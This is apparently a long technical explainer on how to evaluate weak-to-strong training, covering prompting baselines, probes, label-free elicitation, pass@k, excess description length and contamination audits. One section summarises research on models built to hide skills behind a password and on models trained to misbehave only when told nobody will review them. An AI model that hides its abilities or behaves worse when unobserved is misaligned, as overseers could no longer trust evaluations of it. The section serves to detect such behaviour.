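A high prompting score shows that the student needs little help with the task, but it doesn't show why. Burns and colleagues conjecture that pretraining leakage helps prompting more than it helps fine-tuning, because a prompt should work best when it resembles the model's pretraining data. They left testing this to future work. If they are right, the prompting baseline is hardest to beat on public benchmarks, and weak training will seem to add little there. On a task that rarely appears on the web, a student could do poorly when prompted and still represent the concept.

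A low baseline score may only mean that the prompt was bad. *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports a stray space at the end of a prompt that other researchers had used with Meta's Llama models. Llama's training text rarely has a space followed by a separate word, except when the word is a number, so when given "The capital of France is" plus a space, the model continued with a distance in kilometres. On the task of picking which of two blog posts a man had written, the earlier researchers had reported about 65% accuracy for zero-shot prompting and 80% for prompts full of correctly labelled examples. Shrivastava and colleagues got about 75% and 78%, which reduces the apparent effect of the labels from 15 points to three. They suspect that the results differ partly because the prompts were formatted differently.

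Few-shot prompts with random labels show the model the format and the kind of question but contain no information about the answers. On three tasks, they recovered between 53% and 93% of the gap between zero-shot prompting and prompting with many correct labels. For choosing the better of two chatbot replies, a single example with a random label came within a point of correctly labelled examples. Random labels did less well on checking solutions to school mathematics problems, where accuracy levelled off at about 61%, compared with 68% for correct labels. On the blog posts, they did worse than no examples. An evaluator should therefore run both zero-shot and random-label prompts and keep the better score.

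Prompting scores can also help predict where a weak-to-strong method will work. Wen and colleagues took two methods that their AI agents had developed on chat preferences and tested them on mathematics and code. One method relied heavily on the student's zero-shot predictions. It worked on mathematics but failed on code, where those predictions were much weaker.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a linear classifier that the evaluator fits to the model's activations rather than its output. The probes that Burns and colleagues fitted to their base models averaged 72%. If a student trained on weak labels scores 70% on the same tasks, it does worse than a linear probe of the base model.

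The 72% doesn't come entirely from prior knowledge, because the probe learned from correct labels. With enough labels, the probe could find a useful pattern even in activations that encode little more than which words are present. Fitting the same probe to a much smaller pretrained model, or to one with random weights, would show how much of the score depends on what this particular student has learned.

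Fine-tuning the model on weak labels before training the probe raised accuracy to 78%, which has two possible explanations. The base model may already have held the extra information in an earlier layer or in a nonlinear form, and fine-tuning made it readable to the probe. Or fine-tuning may have built the information from the labels. Burns and colleagues probed only the final layer, so their results are consistent with both explanations. If a probe on an earlier layer of the base model also reached 78%, that would favour the first. If none did, the information could still be there in a nonlinear form. Probes on checkpoints saved during pretraining could show when the concept first became readable.

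The probe that scored 78% also did noticeably better than the answers of the weakly trained student, which had learned to reproduce some of its supervisor's mistakes. That score is useful for understanding the training, but it can't serve as a supervisor-free baseline because the supervisor's labels helped produce it.

A probe can also be trained without correct labels for the task. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, trained one only on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. It ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one 87% of the time on Llama 3.1 70B and 67% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B, where guessing would give 50%. Number comparisons contain nothing about malicious code, so the larger model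 seems to represent something like correctness in general.

### Training on the student's own labels

Label-free elicitation replaces the supervisor's labels with labels that the student generates. The best-known recent method is internal coherence maximization, or ICM, which Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. (Jiaxin Wen also led the experiment with AI agents.) ICM searches for a set of labels that the pretrained model finds easy to predict from one another and that contain few contradictions. It gives each labelled set $D$ a score:

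$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, D_{-i}) - I(D)$$

Here $y_i$ is the label of example $x_i$, $D_{-i}$ is the other labelled examples, and $P$ is the probability the model gives to the label after reading those examples in its prompt. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one mathematics problem both marked true. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. Without the second term, the search could succeed by giving every example the same label.

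The search starts from a few examples, typically eight, with random labels. It then repeats three steps:

1. Pick an example and give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the others.
2. Resolve any contradictions this creates.
3. Keep the change if the score rises. If the score falls, keep it only with some probability, which shrinks as the search goes on.

Wen and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3 models, using the 8B model for mathematics and the 70B model for the other tasks. The table gives percent accuracy after training on each set of labels. The GPT-4o labels are majority votes over ten answers from OpenAI's commercial model.

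| Task | Correct or human labels | GPT-4o labels | ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school mathematics problem right? (GSM8K) | 78.1 (correct) | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0 (correct) | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| Which chatbot reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 65.5 (human) | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5 (correct) | 77.0 | 79.7 |

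On the blog posts, five human annotators averaged only about 60%, and the student did far better without using human labels. Wen and colleagues also compared ICM labels with production-quality human labels by training a reward model from Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet on each set, then using each reward model to train an assistant. The two assistants scored about the same on average, with the ICM one ahead on chat and safety and behind on mathematics and code. The reward model trained on human labels was better on average than the ICM one, and it reached 66% on two difficult test sets where most reward models were close to chance.

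An ICM score near the ceiling means the task closely matches a concept the student already has. The researchers also tested labels that were as accurate as ICM's but had random errors. These worked substantially worse in many-shot prompts, probably because ICM's errors fit the model's own understanding of the task. So a supervisor's accuracy alone doesn't determine how well its labels bring out a concept.

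ICM fails when nothing leads the model to favor the intended concept. Wen and colleagues paired poems so that the better one was always the one that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to judge which was better. ICM did no better than guessing. Even error-prone labels could teach this rule, as they could the "blicket" rule. If a student trained on weak labels learned the rule and outperformed its supervisor, a label-free baseline at 50% would show that it had learned the rule from the labels, even though it already understood the word "sun".

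### Problems with label-free scores

Some methods that researchers call label-free have used correct labels. Shrivastava and colleagues re-examined ICM and found that its TruthfulQA set-up leaks label information, because the consistency rule groups answers by whether they are in fact true or false. One question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host its national government, and the proposed answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. The rule forces all four to share a label, so a model that confidently labels London false also correctly labels Saint Petersburg false, even if it has no information about that city.

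Contrast-consistent search, an older method, has a similar problem. It looks for a direction in the activations along which a statement and its negation get opposite, confident scores, but it doesn't identify which end means "true". Even when Wen and colleagues used correct labels to pick the better end and layer, the method reached only 67% on the mathematics task and 63% on TruthfulQA.

Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM with the official code. On chatbot replies, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before it had labelled 256 examples. ICM's inventors confirmed that the settings were the same, and other researchers reported similar problems. But simpler methods nearly matched the published results. One repeatedly uses the model's own predictions as the examples in its next prompt and removes contradictions. Fine-tuning with this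 method closed 91% to 99% of the gap between the untrained model and one trained on correct labels.

That result depended on small training sets of about 2,000 examples. With about 30,000, correct labels raised accuracy by roughly another ten points, while the label-free methods improved less, stayed flat or fell to between 50% and 55%. Shrivastava and colleagues infer that larger training runs probably teach the model something new. Burns and colleagues describe the strong ceiling as what the strong model knows. That description may be nearly accurate for a ceiling model trained on 2,000 correct labels, but one trained on 30,000 may have gained several points from what the labels taught it. PGR would then count a failure to learn new material as a failure of elicitation.

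The benchmarks in these studies are also unusually favourable, since truth is the most obvious feature that separates the two labels. Canavan and colleagues added competing features and tested several label-free methods, though not ICM itself or weak-to-strong training. In one version of the mathematics task, the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random, and most methods lost more than ten points. On a set of political statements, nearly every method's labels tracked the speaker's political leaning more closely than factual accuracy, even though the prompt asked about accuracy. A low label-free score can therefore mean that the student has the right concept but another is more prominent. A high score could also come from the wrong concept if it coincides with the right one in the test data.

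None of this distinguishes a general concept from leaked answers. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) describes label-free methods as semi-supervised once pretraining is counted, because the pretrained model supplies the prior expectations that decide which labels seem coherent. Wen and colleagues cite near-chance zero-shot accuracy (48% on mathematics and 60% on TruthfulQA) as one argument against contamination. This is weak evidence, because a model can store an answer but fail to produce it in an unfamiliar format, and their prompts had the stray space. Their experiment with the Claude assistant is better evidence, because they report that its training data was not in the pretraining text.

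### Drawing many answers

Repeated sampling measures whether a model can produce a right answer at all. The evaluator draws $k$ answers to each question and counts the question as solved if at least one is correct. Pass@k is the share of questions solved, so pass@1 is the accuracy of a single sampled answer. If a trained model solves a problem on its first try and the base model solves it at $k = 256$, training may only have raised the probability of an answer the base model could already give.

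The measure credits guessing. If each attempt has a probability $p$ of being right by luck, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Five random guesses at a yes-or-no question include the right answer 97% of the time, so pass@k is useless for most of the tasks in weak-to-strong experiments. Open-ended questions reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. For example, answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses per problem would include the right answer for about 64% of the problems.

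An evaluator can reduce the problem of lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind the correct answers or by using programming tasks, where guesses very rarely pass a full set of tests. But pass@k also assumes that someone can pick out the one good answer among hundreds. A weak supervisor often can't, so a high score may reflect an ability that nobody could use. A low score isn't conclusive either, since the models that Gekhman and colleagues tested sometimes represented a correct answer internally but never gave it in 1,000 attempts.

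### Does reinforcement learning go beyond the base model?

Pass@k is central to a dispute about reinforcement learning, which trains a model on problems by making its rewarded attempts more likely. In the version at issue, a program checks each final answer, so there is no weak supervisor. But as with weak-to-strong training, the question is whether training adds ability or brings out ability the model already had from pretraining.

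In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems when $k$, the number of attempts per problem, was small. At tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at $k = 128$. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 while pass@256 fell. Yue, Chen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning, as practised then, made the base model's existing solutions more frequent and eliminated some of its rarer ones.

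To check whether the base model had guessed its correct answers, the researchers read all the reasoning that led to a correct answer on the hardest school mathematics problems it could solve at all. Of 25 such problems, 24 had at least one sound solution. On the AIME, five of six did, with one unclear case left out. Their evidence that the trained model's reasoning already existed in the base model is weaker, because they compared the probabilities the base model assigned to solutions on only two problems.

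For contrast, they tested distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's written solutions. A 7B model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 stayed well above its base model at every $k$ they tried, which is roughly how a pass@k curve should look when training teaches a model something new.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) later reported gains beyond the base model in both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. The method finds problems at the edge of what the base model can solve, gives the model guidance from a teacher on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. Because the teacher introduces new reasoning, the result shows that teacher guidance and reinforcement learning together can extend what a model can solve, but leaves open whether reinforcement learning could do so alone.

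Other researchers ask whether training can combine skills that the model already has. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) uses Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target (for example, 3 × 5 + 8 = 23). After reinforcement learning, models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on and used arrangements of operations absent from their training. Pass@k would not detect the new arrangements, because it counts solved puzzles regardless of how they were solved. *Composition-RL* (2026) chains mathematics problems so that the answer to one feeds into the next. Training on chains of two raised a 4B model's average accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69%, and a 30B model's from 58% to 78%. These are averages over eight attempts, so they don't show whether the base models could have solved the same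 chains in hundreds of attempts.

In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on two separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each, but in almost all cases failed on problems that needed both. Accuracy on problems that called for a new strategy stayed near zero in most settings. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning taught a model to solve longer chains of algebra problems only if the model had already seen some two-part chains during fine-tuning. Without them, it gained nothing, even though it had the individual skills. The paper notes a tension with work by Lifan Yuan and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has.

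Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of $k$. Suppose a base model gets each step of a problem right half the time, independently of the other steps. It completes a ten-step problem about once in 1,000 attempts, so pass@1024 is about 63%, which suggests the ability was already there. It completes a twenty-step problem about once in a million attempts, so pass@1024 is about 0.1%. Training that made every step reliable would solve both problems. By the pass@k test, it would have elicited the first ability and taught the second, although the change in the model was the same. Pass@k therefore doesn't give a fixed boundary between elicitation and teaching. Results from 2025 on small models also don't settle what longer training of larger ones can do, and Yue and colleagues left open the effect of scaling up the training.

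### Reporting the gain over the best baseline

A weak-to-strong result should come with a second number beside PGR:

$$\text{gain over baseline} = \text{student} - \text{best supervisor-free baseline}$$

For example, on the blog-post task, the human annotators scored 60%, while Shrivastava and colleagues got 78% from prompts with many correct labels and 75% from a zero-shot prompt. If the annotators are the weak supervisor and 78% is the ceiling, the zero-shot prompt has a PGR of 0.83 (15/18) without any training or any label from the annotators. A student that reached 76% after training on the annotators' labels would have a PGR of 0.89 but would beat the zero-shot prompt by only one point. That one-point gain is a better estimate of what the annotators contributed than the PGR.

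The comparison is only as reliable as the search for baselines. An evaluator should try zero-shot prompts, few-shot prompts with random labels and with correct labels, and at least one label-free method, and should choose among prompts and settings using examples outside the test set. Reporting how many correct labels each baseline used also helps. A five-shot prompt needs five, while a probe may need thousands, which makes it closer to a second ceiling than to a baseline, so its score should be reported separately. Pass@k should also be reported separately, with the value of $k$, because it relies on someone who can recognize the right answer.

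A gain near zero means the student could have done about as well without the supervisor, whether it relied on a general concept or on memorized answers. A large gain is harder to interpret, because the labels may have taught the student something, or every baseline may have failed to bring out what the student already knew, as the prompts with the stray space did. To tell these apart, an evaluator has to look at how much the student could have learned from the labels.

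## Measuring how much the training labels taught

Two student models can both improve from 50% to 90% accuracy on a yes-or-no task, one after four labelled examples and the other after a hundred. Four labels hold about four bits of information, which may be enough to elicit a capability but is far too little to teach one like chemistry. The less information a student needs from its labels to make a given improvement, the more of the capability it probably already had.

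*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) defines a quantity based on this idea, called excess description length (EDL). EDL estimates how many bits of information a model learned from its training labels that help it predict new ones.

### From loss to bits

If a model gives the correct label a probability of $p$, its loss on that label is $-\log_2 p$ bits. That is 1 bit at a probability of 50%, about 0.3 at 81%, 0.2 at 87% and 0 at certainty. The loss is also the number of bits an ideal code built from the model's predictions would need to transmit the label.

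Donoway and colleagues explain EDL with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model. Alice has the training questions and their labels, and Bob has only the questions. Alice sends the first label, encoded using the model's current predictions, and both then train their copies on it in exactly the same way. They repeat this for every label. Bob ends up with the same trained model as Alice, although she never sent him its weights. The total length of her messages is the sum of the losses, each measured before the model trained on that example.

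Not all of those bits improved the model. Even after training, it is unsure about new labels, and the average loss on a test set shows by how much. EDL subtracts that remaining uncertainty once for each of the $n$ training examples:

$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i - n\,L_{\text{test}}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ before the model trains on it, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the final test loss.

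Suppose a student has losses of 1.0, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 bits on four examples and a final test loss of 0.2. The losses add up to 1.7, and subtracting 4 × 0.2 leaves an EDL of 0.9 bits, 0.8 of which come from the first label. If another student's loss falls evenly from 1.0 to 0.2 over 100 examples, its losses average 0.6 and add up to 60, and subtracting 100 × 0.2 leaves an EDL of about 40 bits. Both students start at 1.0 and finish at 0.2, so comparing their losses only before and after training would not distinguish them.

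An evaluator can compute EDL from an ordinary training log and a test set. The sum covers only the first pass through the data, so further passes matter only if they change the test loss. The result also depends on the training settings. For example, if the learning rate is too low, losses stay high for longer, which can make elicitation look like teaching. Comparisons between students should therefore use the same settings and, ideally, several random orderings of the examples.

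### What high and low values mean

Some simplified cases show how to read the number. If every label is a coin flip, the student's loss is about one bit per label during training and one bit per label on the test, so EDL is zero on average. The student may memorize the training labels, but that doesn't help it predict new ones. This gives evaluators a simple check, which is to shuffle the labels and train again. If EDL is still clearly positive, something is wrong with the measurement. (The theory covers only supervised training. In reinforcement learning, even random rewards have raised some models' scores.)

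Suppose the student has eight stored rules, all equally plausible, and each gives a different answer to the first question. Encoding the label for that question takes three bits, because $\log_2 8 = 3$, and the label rules out seven of the rules. The student can then use the remaining rule on every later question. Three bits produced a large gain because the student already had the rule and the label only identified which one applied.

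Yes-or-no labels are less efficient. Donoway and colleagues argue that a single label can provide many bits about the underlying rule, but only a surprising label does. If just one of the eight rules predicts "yes" and the label is "yes", the student gains three bits and identifies the rule. But that happens one time in eight, and the label provides only about half a bit on average. A yes-or-no label provides at most one bit on average, so choosing among eight rules takes an average of at least three labels.

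Learning the answer format can add a misleading spike at the start. A base model that predicts another exam question might give "yes" a probability of one in a thousand. Encoding the first label then takes about ten bits, although the student has learned only the answer format. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself or normalizing the output, for example by rescaling the probabilities of "yes" and "no" to add up to one. Showing the format in the prompt also helps.

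As the training set grows, EDL per example should fall from the start in elicitation but rise before it falls in teaching. Suppose a task consists of 100 unrelated facts, each question tests one of them, and seeing a fact once saves the student one bit on every later question about it. For this case, Donoway and colleagues' formula gives an EDL per example of about 0.05 bits with 10 training examples, 0.30 with 179 and 0.10 with 1,000. The value is low with 10 examples because the student still lacks most of the facts it needs for the test, and it is low with 1,000 because most examples repeat what the student has already learned. Distinguishing the two curves requires several training runs on sets of different sizes, and a format spike can make a teaching curve fall at first too.

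EDL is also an average over all questions, so a rule that saves one bit on 2% of them adds only about 0.02 bits per example. From the labels, a student could therefore learn something that determines its answers to a few test items while its EDL hardly changes.

A low EDL doesn't prove that the student had the rule before training, either. In the "blicket" rule, one made-up word decides the answer. A learner that starts with 50,000 equally likely words needs only about 16 bits to find the right one. The rule is new to the student, but it takes few bits to learn because it is simple and the student can already recognize words. EDL measures how far the student's prior was from the task, and pretraining on similar material is only one possible reason for a small distance.

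### Results from language models

*Bits That Count* (2026), the empirical companion to the theory, reports that when a model already has a capability, a few bits from a single example are often enough to elicit a large part of the model's maximum performance. Teaching a new capability to a comparable level takes orders of magnitude more information. The tasks include arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning.

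In their main experiments, Donoway and colleagues tested Llama 3 models with one to eight billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion. As they added data, EDL per token fell steadily in elicitation but rose at first in teaching. When they shuffled the labels, EDL dropped to nearly zero.

The strongest evidence comes from an experiment that changed what the model had already learned but kept the target task the same. Most comparisons between elicitation and teaching use different tasks, which may differ in difficulty as well as familiarity. In this experiment, the researchers first taught the model multiplication in operator notation and then measured how much information it needed to learn the target task. The earlier training reduced that amount by a factor of roughly 10 to 100 and changed the curve from the teaching pattern to the elicitation pattern.

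Donoway and colleagues also examined how much information training can store in a small number of parameters. Developers often leave a model's original weights alone and train a small set of added ones, called an adapter. Adapters began to do clearly worse than full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable parameter in elicitation, and at more than 1 bit in teaching. For an adapter with 10,000 parameters, that would be 100 to 1,000 bits in elicitation and more than 10,000 in teaching. They say the theoretical basis for these thresholds is still an open question, so for now the thresholds are weak evidence for classifying a new task.

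EDL also measures loss, while PGR measures accuracy, and lower loss doesn't always mean higher accuracy. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports fine-tuning Qwen2.5 models on 29 worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1. The 32B model recovered much of the performance of a reasoning model, but the 1.5B and 7B models improved little or got worse, even though their loss on held-out text fell. A student can therefore have a positive EDL and gain no accuracy.

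### Counting trained parameters

Another way to limit information is to let training change very few of the model's parameters. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, Donoway, Joren, Somani and colleagues (2025) trained only randomly chosen parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. The relationship between the number of parameters trained and the share of the gap recovered followed an S-shaped logistic curve across task formats, model families and model sizes.

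These numbers are very small. By comparison, the smallest standard form of LoRA, a common type of adapter, trains about 2.5 million parameters on a 7B Qwen2.5 model, according to *How Low Can You Go* (2026). A hundred parameters can't store the contents of a science textbook, so most of the knowledge those models needed must already have been in the fixed weights.

The 50% and 95% are measured from the untrained model rather than from a weak supervisor, so they are not PGR values. Part of each may come from learning the answer format. The counts are upper bounds, because a better choice of parameters might need fewer.

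The number of parameters that need training also depends heavily on the training method. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) used reinforcement learning to bring a Qwen2.5 model to 91% on the GSM8K mathematics problems by training 13 parameters, 26 bytes in total. Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well. The model had the same prior knowledge in both cases, so the parameter count doesn't measure that knowledge alone.

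*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general measure, the length of the shortest program that, given access to the model's weights, reaches a given score on a task. The program may contain a prompt, training data or an adapter. Nobody can compute the minimum length, but any program that reaches the score gives an upper bound. For some tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance.

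Their comparison of models at different stages of training complicates any simple rule that little information means elicitation. Pretrained models could perform well on mathematics, translation and instruction following, but reaching their best performance typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes. After the developers' own post-training, much shorter programs reached the same level. By this measure, a base model can depend on its pretraining for a task and still need a lot of information to perform it well. The students in OpenAI's experiment were base models, so even if they absorbed a lot of information, that would not show that pretraining contributed little.

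Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to set a program length below which an adaptation counts as superficial, because they see no principled way to choose one. EDL also has no principled threshold. Researchers can use it to find that one student needed 50 times as much information as another under the same conditions, but not to judge whether 40 bits is high or low on its own.

### Models with a skill hidden on purpose

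One way to calibrate these measures is to use a model known to have the skill. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. It then tried to recover the hidden skill by fine-tuning without the password. The models' performance with the password showed how much skill there was to recover.

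A single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving competition mathematics. Recovering most of it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, took a few hundred examples. The researchers suggest that whole solutions are more informative and harder to memorize than multiple-choice answers. An evaluator who counted examples rather than bits might conclude that the models had to be taught the MMLU material when they already knew it.

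When the locked models trained on answers from a weak supervisor, Llama 7B, they did better than Llama 7B but often remained far below their own performance with the password. Adding more of these answers didn't close the gap. The models had the skill, but the weak labels didn't bring all of it out. A student with a PGR of 0.5 may therefore already have the rest of the skill.

Hidden skills of this kind may be easier to recover than natural ones. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that they trained their models directly on good answers, which may make the skill unusually prominent. In a small test with sequences of simple functions, models that learned the password rule from the beginning needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that learned it through later fine-tuning. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, built models with more robustly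 hidden skills. Prompting recovered the hidden skill on multiple-choice questions, but on a coding task only fine-tuning did, so an evaluator relying on a prompting baseline would have wrongly concluded that these models couldn't code.

The comparison also needs a control model that lacks the hidden behaviour. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained five versions of Qwen3-8B to misbehave only when told in the prompt that nobody would review the response. One, for example, ignored clear dangers in the user's plans. Five matching controls never misbehaved. Ten kinds of prompting attack failed to separate the two groups. The researchers then trained all ten models on 450 open examples of the bad behaviour, updating only 5% of the parameters. In every pair, the model with the hidden behaviour learned it faster.

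The result depended on the share of parameters trained. Neither model learned anything when too few were trained, and both learned the behaviour easily when too many were. The useful range was usually 3 to 10%, but higher for one of the behaviours and for some larger models. An evaluator who tried only one setting could easily miss the difference between the two models. Kane and colleagues also studied tendencies rather than abilities, since any of these models could have produced the bad responses. They didn't establish how often the method gives false positives or false negatives.

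The same design would work for weak-to-strong training. Using the function task from Greenblatt and colleagues, an evaluator could train one small model on all 32 functions, with half of them hidden behind a password, and another model on only the half that isn't hidden. The evaluator would then train both models on the same weak labels. If a method can't distinguish the two resulting students, there is little reason to trust its results on SciQ.

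### Labels from a weak supervisor

Donoway and colleagues' guarantees, including that EDL is never negative on average, assume that the training and test labels come from the same distribution and that training doesn't make the model worse on average. In weak-to-strong training, the student learns from the supervisor's labels but the evaluator tests it on correct ones, so the first assumption fails whenever the supervisor makes mistakes.

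If the test also uses the supervisor's labels, the assumption holds, but EDL measures something different. Suppose the supervisor consistently marks long answers as true. A student that learns this habit will predict the supervisor's labels better, and EDL counts that improvement as learned structure, even though the habit makes the student less accurate.

Measuring test loss on correct labels but training loss on the supervisor's labels causes different errors. Suppose a supervisor makes random mistakes on 30% of questions, and a student already knows both the right rule and the error rate. The student therefore gives each correct answer a probability of 70% throughout training and learns nothing. Its average loss is 0.88 bits on the supervisor's labels and 0.51 bits on correct ones. Over 100 examples, EDL is about 37 bits, nearly as much as in the earlier case where the student's loss fell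 evenly from 1.0 to 0.2.

Now suppose that the supervisor's mistakes, 30% of its labels, follow a pattern. A second student's loss on the supervisor's labels falls evenly from 1 bit until the student gives the supervisor's answer a probability of 95% on every question, including those where the supervisor is wrong. These losses add up to about 54 bits. When the student is tested on correct labels, each copied mistake adds more than four bits of loss, which raises the average test loss to about 1.35 bits. EDL is then about -81 bits, although the student has learned a lot about its supervisor.

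| Student, after 100 weak labels | EDL with the supervisor's test labels | EDL with correct test labels |
|---|---|---|
| Knew the rule from the start and learned nothing | 0 bits | 37 bits |
| Learned the supervisor's predictable mistakes | 46 bits | -81 bits |

The run that sets the strong ceiling avoids this problem because it uses correct labels for both training and testing. Its EDL measures how much the student needed to learn to reach the ceiling. If the EDL is only a few bits, any supervisor had little to teach. A standard weak-to-strong experiment already produces the training log for this run, so calculating the EDL takes almost no extra work.

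An evaluator can compare that figure with the EDL from a run that uses the supervisor's labels for both training and testing. In theory, random mistakes shouldn't raise EDL much, because an ideal learner choosing among eight equally plausible rules learns at most three bits on average, however noisy the labels are. But fine-tuning is not an ideal learner, so the comparison needs a third run, using correct labels flipped at random to match the supervisor's error rate. If EDL is 5 bits with correct labels, 8 with randomly flipped ones and 60 with the supervisor's, the student has probably learned a pattern in the supervisor's mistakes.

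If all three figures are low, the student probably needed little from the labels. But low figures, like the supervisor-free baselines, don't show whether the student relied on a general concept or on memorized answers.

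## Looking for test questions in the training data

A contamination audit checks whether a student model could have memorized the answers to the test questions. The auditor searches the training text for copies of the questions, or looks for signs in the model's behaviour that it was trained on them. The available methods depend on how much of the model and its data the auditor can see.

| What the auditor can see | Test | What it can flag |
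|---|---|---|
| The training text | Shared runs of words | Single items |
| The training text | Search for paraphrases and translations | Single items |
| The probabilities the model gives to a text | Preference for the published order of the questions | A whole benchmark |
| Only the model's output | Scores on original and rewritten questions | A whole benchmark |
| Only the model's output | Recitation of other test questions | Single items |
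| Only the model's output | Effect of added context on the next word | A whole dataset |

### Searching the training text

The oldest check looks for n-grams (runs of $n$ consecutive words) that appear in both the training text and the benchmark. OpenAI used 13-word runs for GPT-3 and 50-character stretches for GPT-4. A ten-word question can never match at $n = 13$, but lowering $n$ to 5 produces many matches on common phrases. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) reports that the flagged share differs between benchmarks and that a reasonable $n$ depends on the length of their texts.

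An overlap check flags a test question when its overlap with the training data passes a threshold, so it has no null hypothesis and no known error rate. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) proposes judging each overlap measure by whether the questions it flags give the model an advantage, and applies this to 13 benchmarks and seven models. The null hypothesis is then that a model does no better on flagged questions than it would have without the overlap.

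False positives often come from shared sources. The reading test SQuAD uses passages from Wikipedia, so its passages match almost any web corpus even if none of its questions leaked. Such a match may still matter in a weak-to-strong experiment, because a student model trained on the textbook paragraphs behind SciQ's questions has the kind of advantage that Burns and colleagues called pretraining leakage. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) treats exposure to source documents as a separate type of contamination, because keeping the test questions private does not prevent it. An auditor should therefore record question matches and source matches separately.

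Paraphrases are the main false negatives. To find them, Ari Spiesberger and colleagues, in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched about 260 gigabytes of training data for Olmo 3, an open model with published training data. The search covered all of the post-training data and a 1% sample of the pretraining data, in three steps:

1. Convert every test item and training passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that puts texts with similar meanings close together.
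2. For each test item, collect the training passages with the most similar embeddings.
3. Have a language model judge whether learning to solve the passage's problem would be enough to solve the test item.

They found such near-equivalents for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, and for every problem in MBPP. No single standard overlap filter removed more than 6.5% of the matching pairs, and all the filters together removed 11% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP.

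One duplicate among 100 candidate passages is enough to flag an item, so even a small error rate in the judge matters. In a check against human labels, the judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of unrelated pairs. At that rate, 100 unrelated passages would produce at least one false alarm for more than 99% of items. The real rate must have been much lower, since 24% of the CodeForces problems had no flagged passage and a stronger model rechecked the pairs that the first judge had accepted. For MBPP, about 40% of the closest matches were duplicates, far more than judging errors could explain. The true figures are probably higher, because the search skipped 99% of the pretraining text and the judge missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which the training passage covered only part of the problem or a more general version of it.

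MBPP's 100% also shows how hard it is to define a leaked question. One of its problems asks for a function that flattens a nested list. Any large collection of code will contain that exercise, so a student model can have trained on it even if nobody copied the benchmark.

*Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026) notes that matching on surface text also misses translated test questions. An embedding search can catch them only if the embeddings work across languages. An auditor can check this by planting a few translated questions in the corpus and searching for them.

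### The published order of the questions

Few developers publish their training text, but some let outsiders see the probability a model gives to any passage. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) uses these probabilities to test whether a model gives a benchmark's questions a higher probability in their published order than in other orders. If the published order is arbitrary, a model that never saw the file should not favor it, but a model trained on the file may have learned which question follows which.

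The simplest version compares the probability of the whole file with its probability after many random shuffles. That requires a lot of computation, because $m$ shuffles can't give a p-value below $1/(m+1)$. Oren and colleagues instead cut the file into blocks of neighbouring questions and compute for each block

$$s_i = \log p(\text{block } i \text{ as published}) - \text{average of } \log p(\text{block } i \text{ shuffled})$$

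The null hypothesis is that the model is independent of the benchmark, in which case the $s_i$ average zero. A t-test gives the probability of an average at least as high as the observed one if this hypothesis were true.

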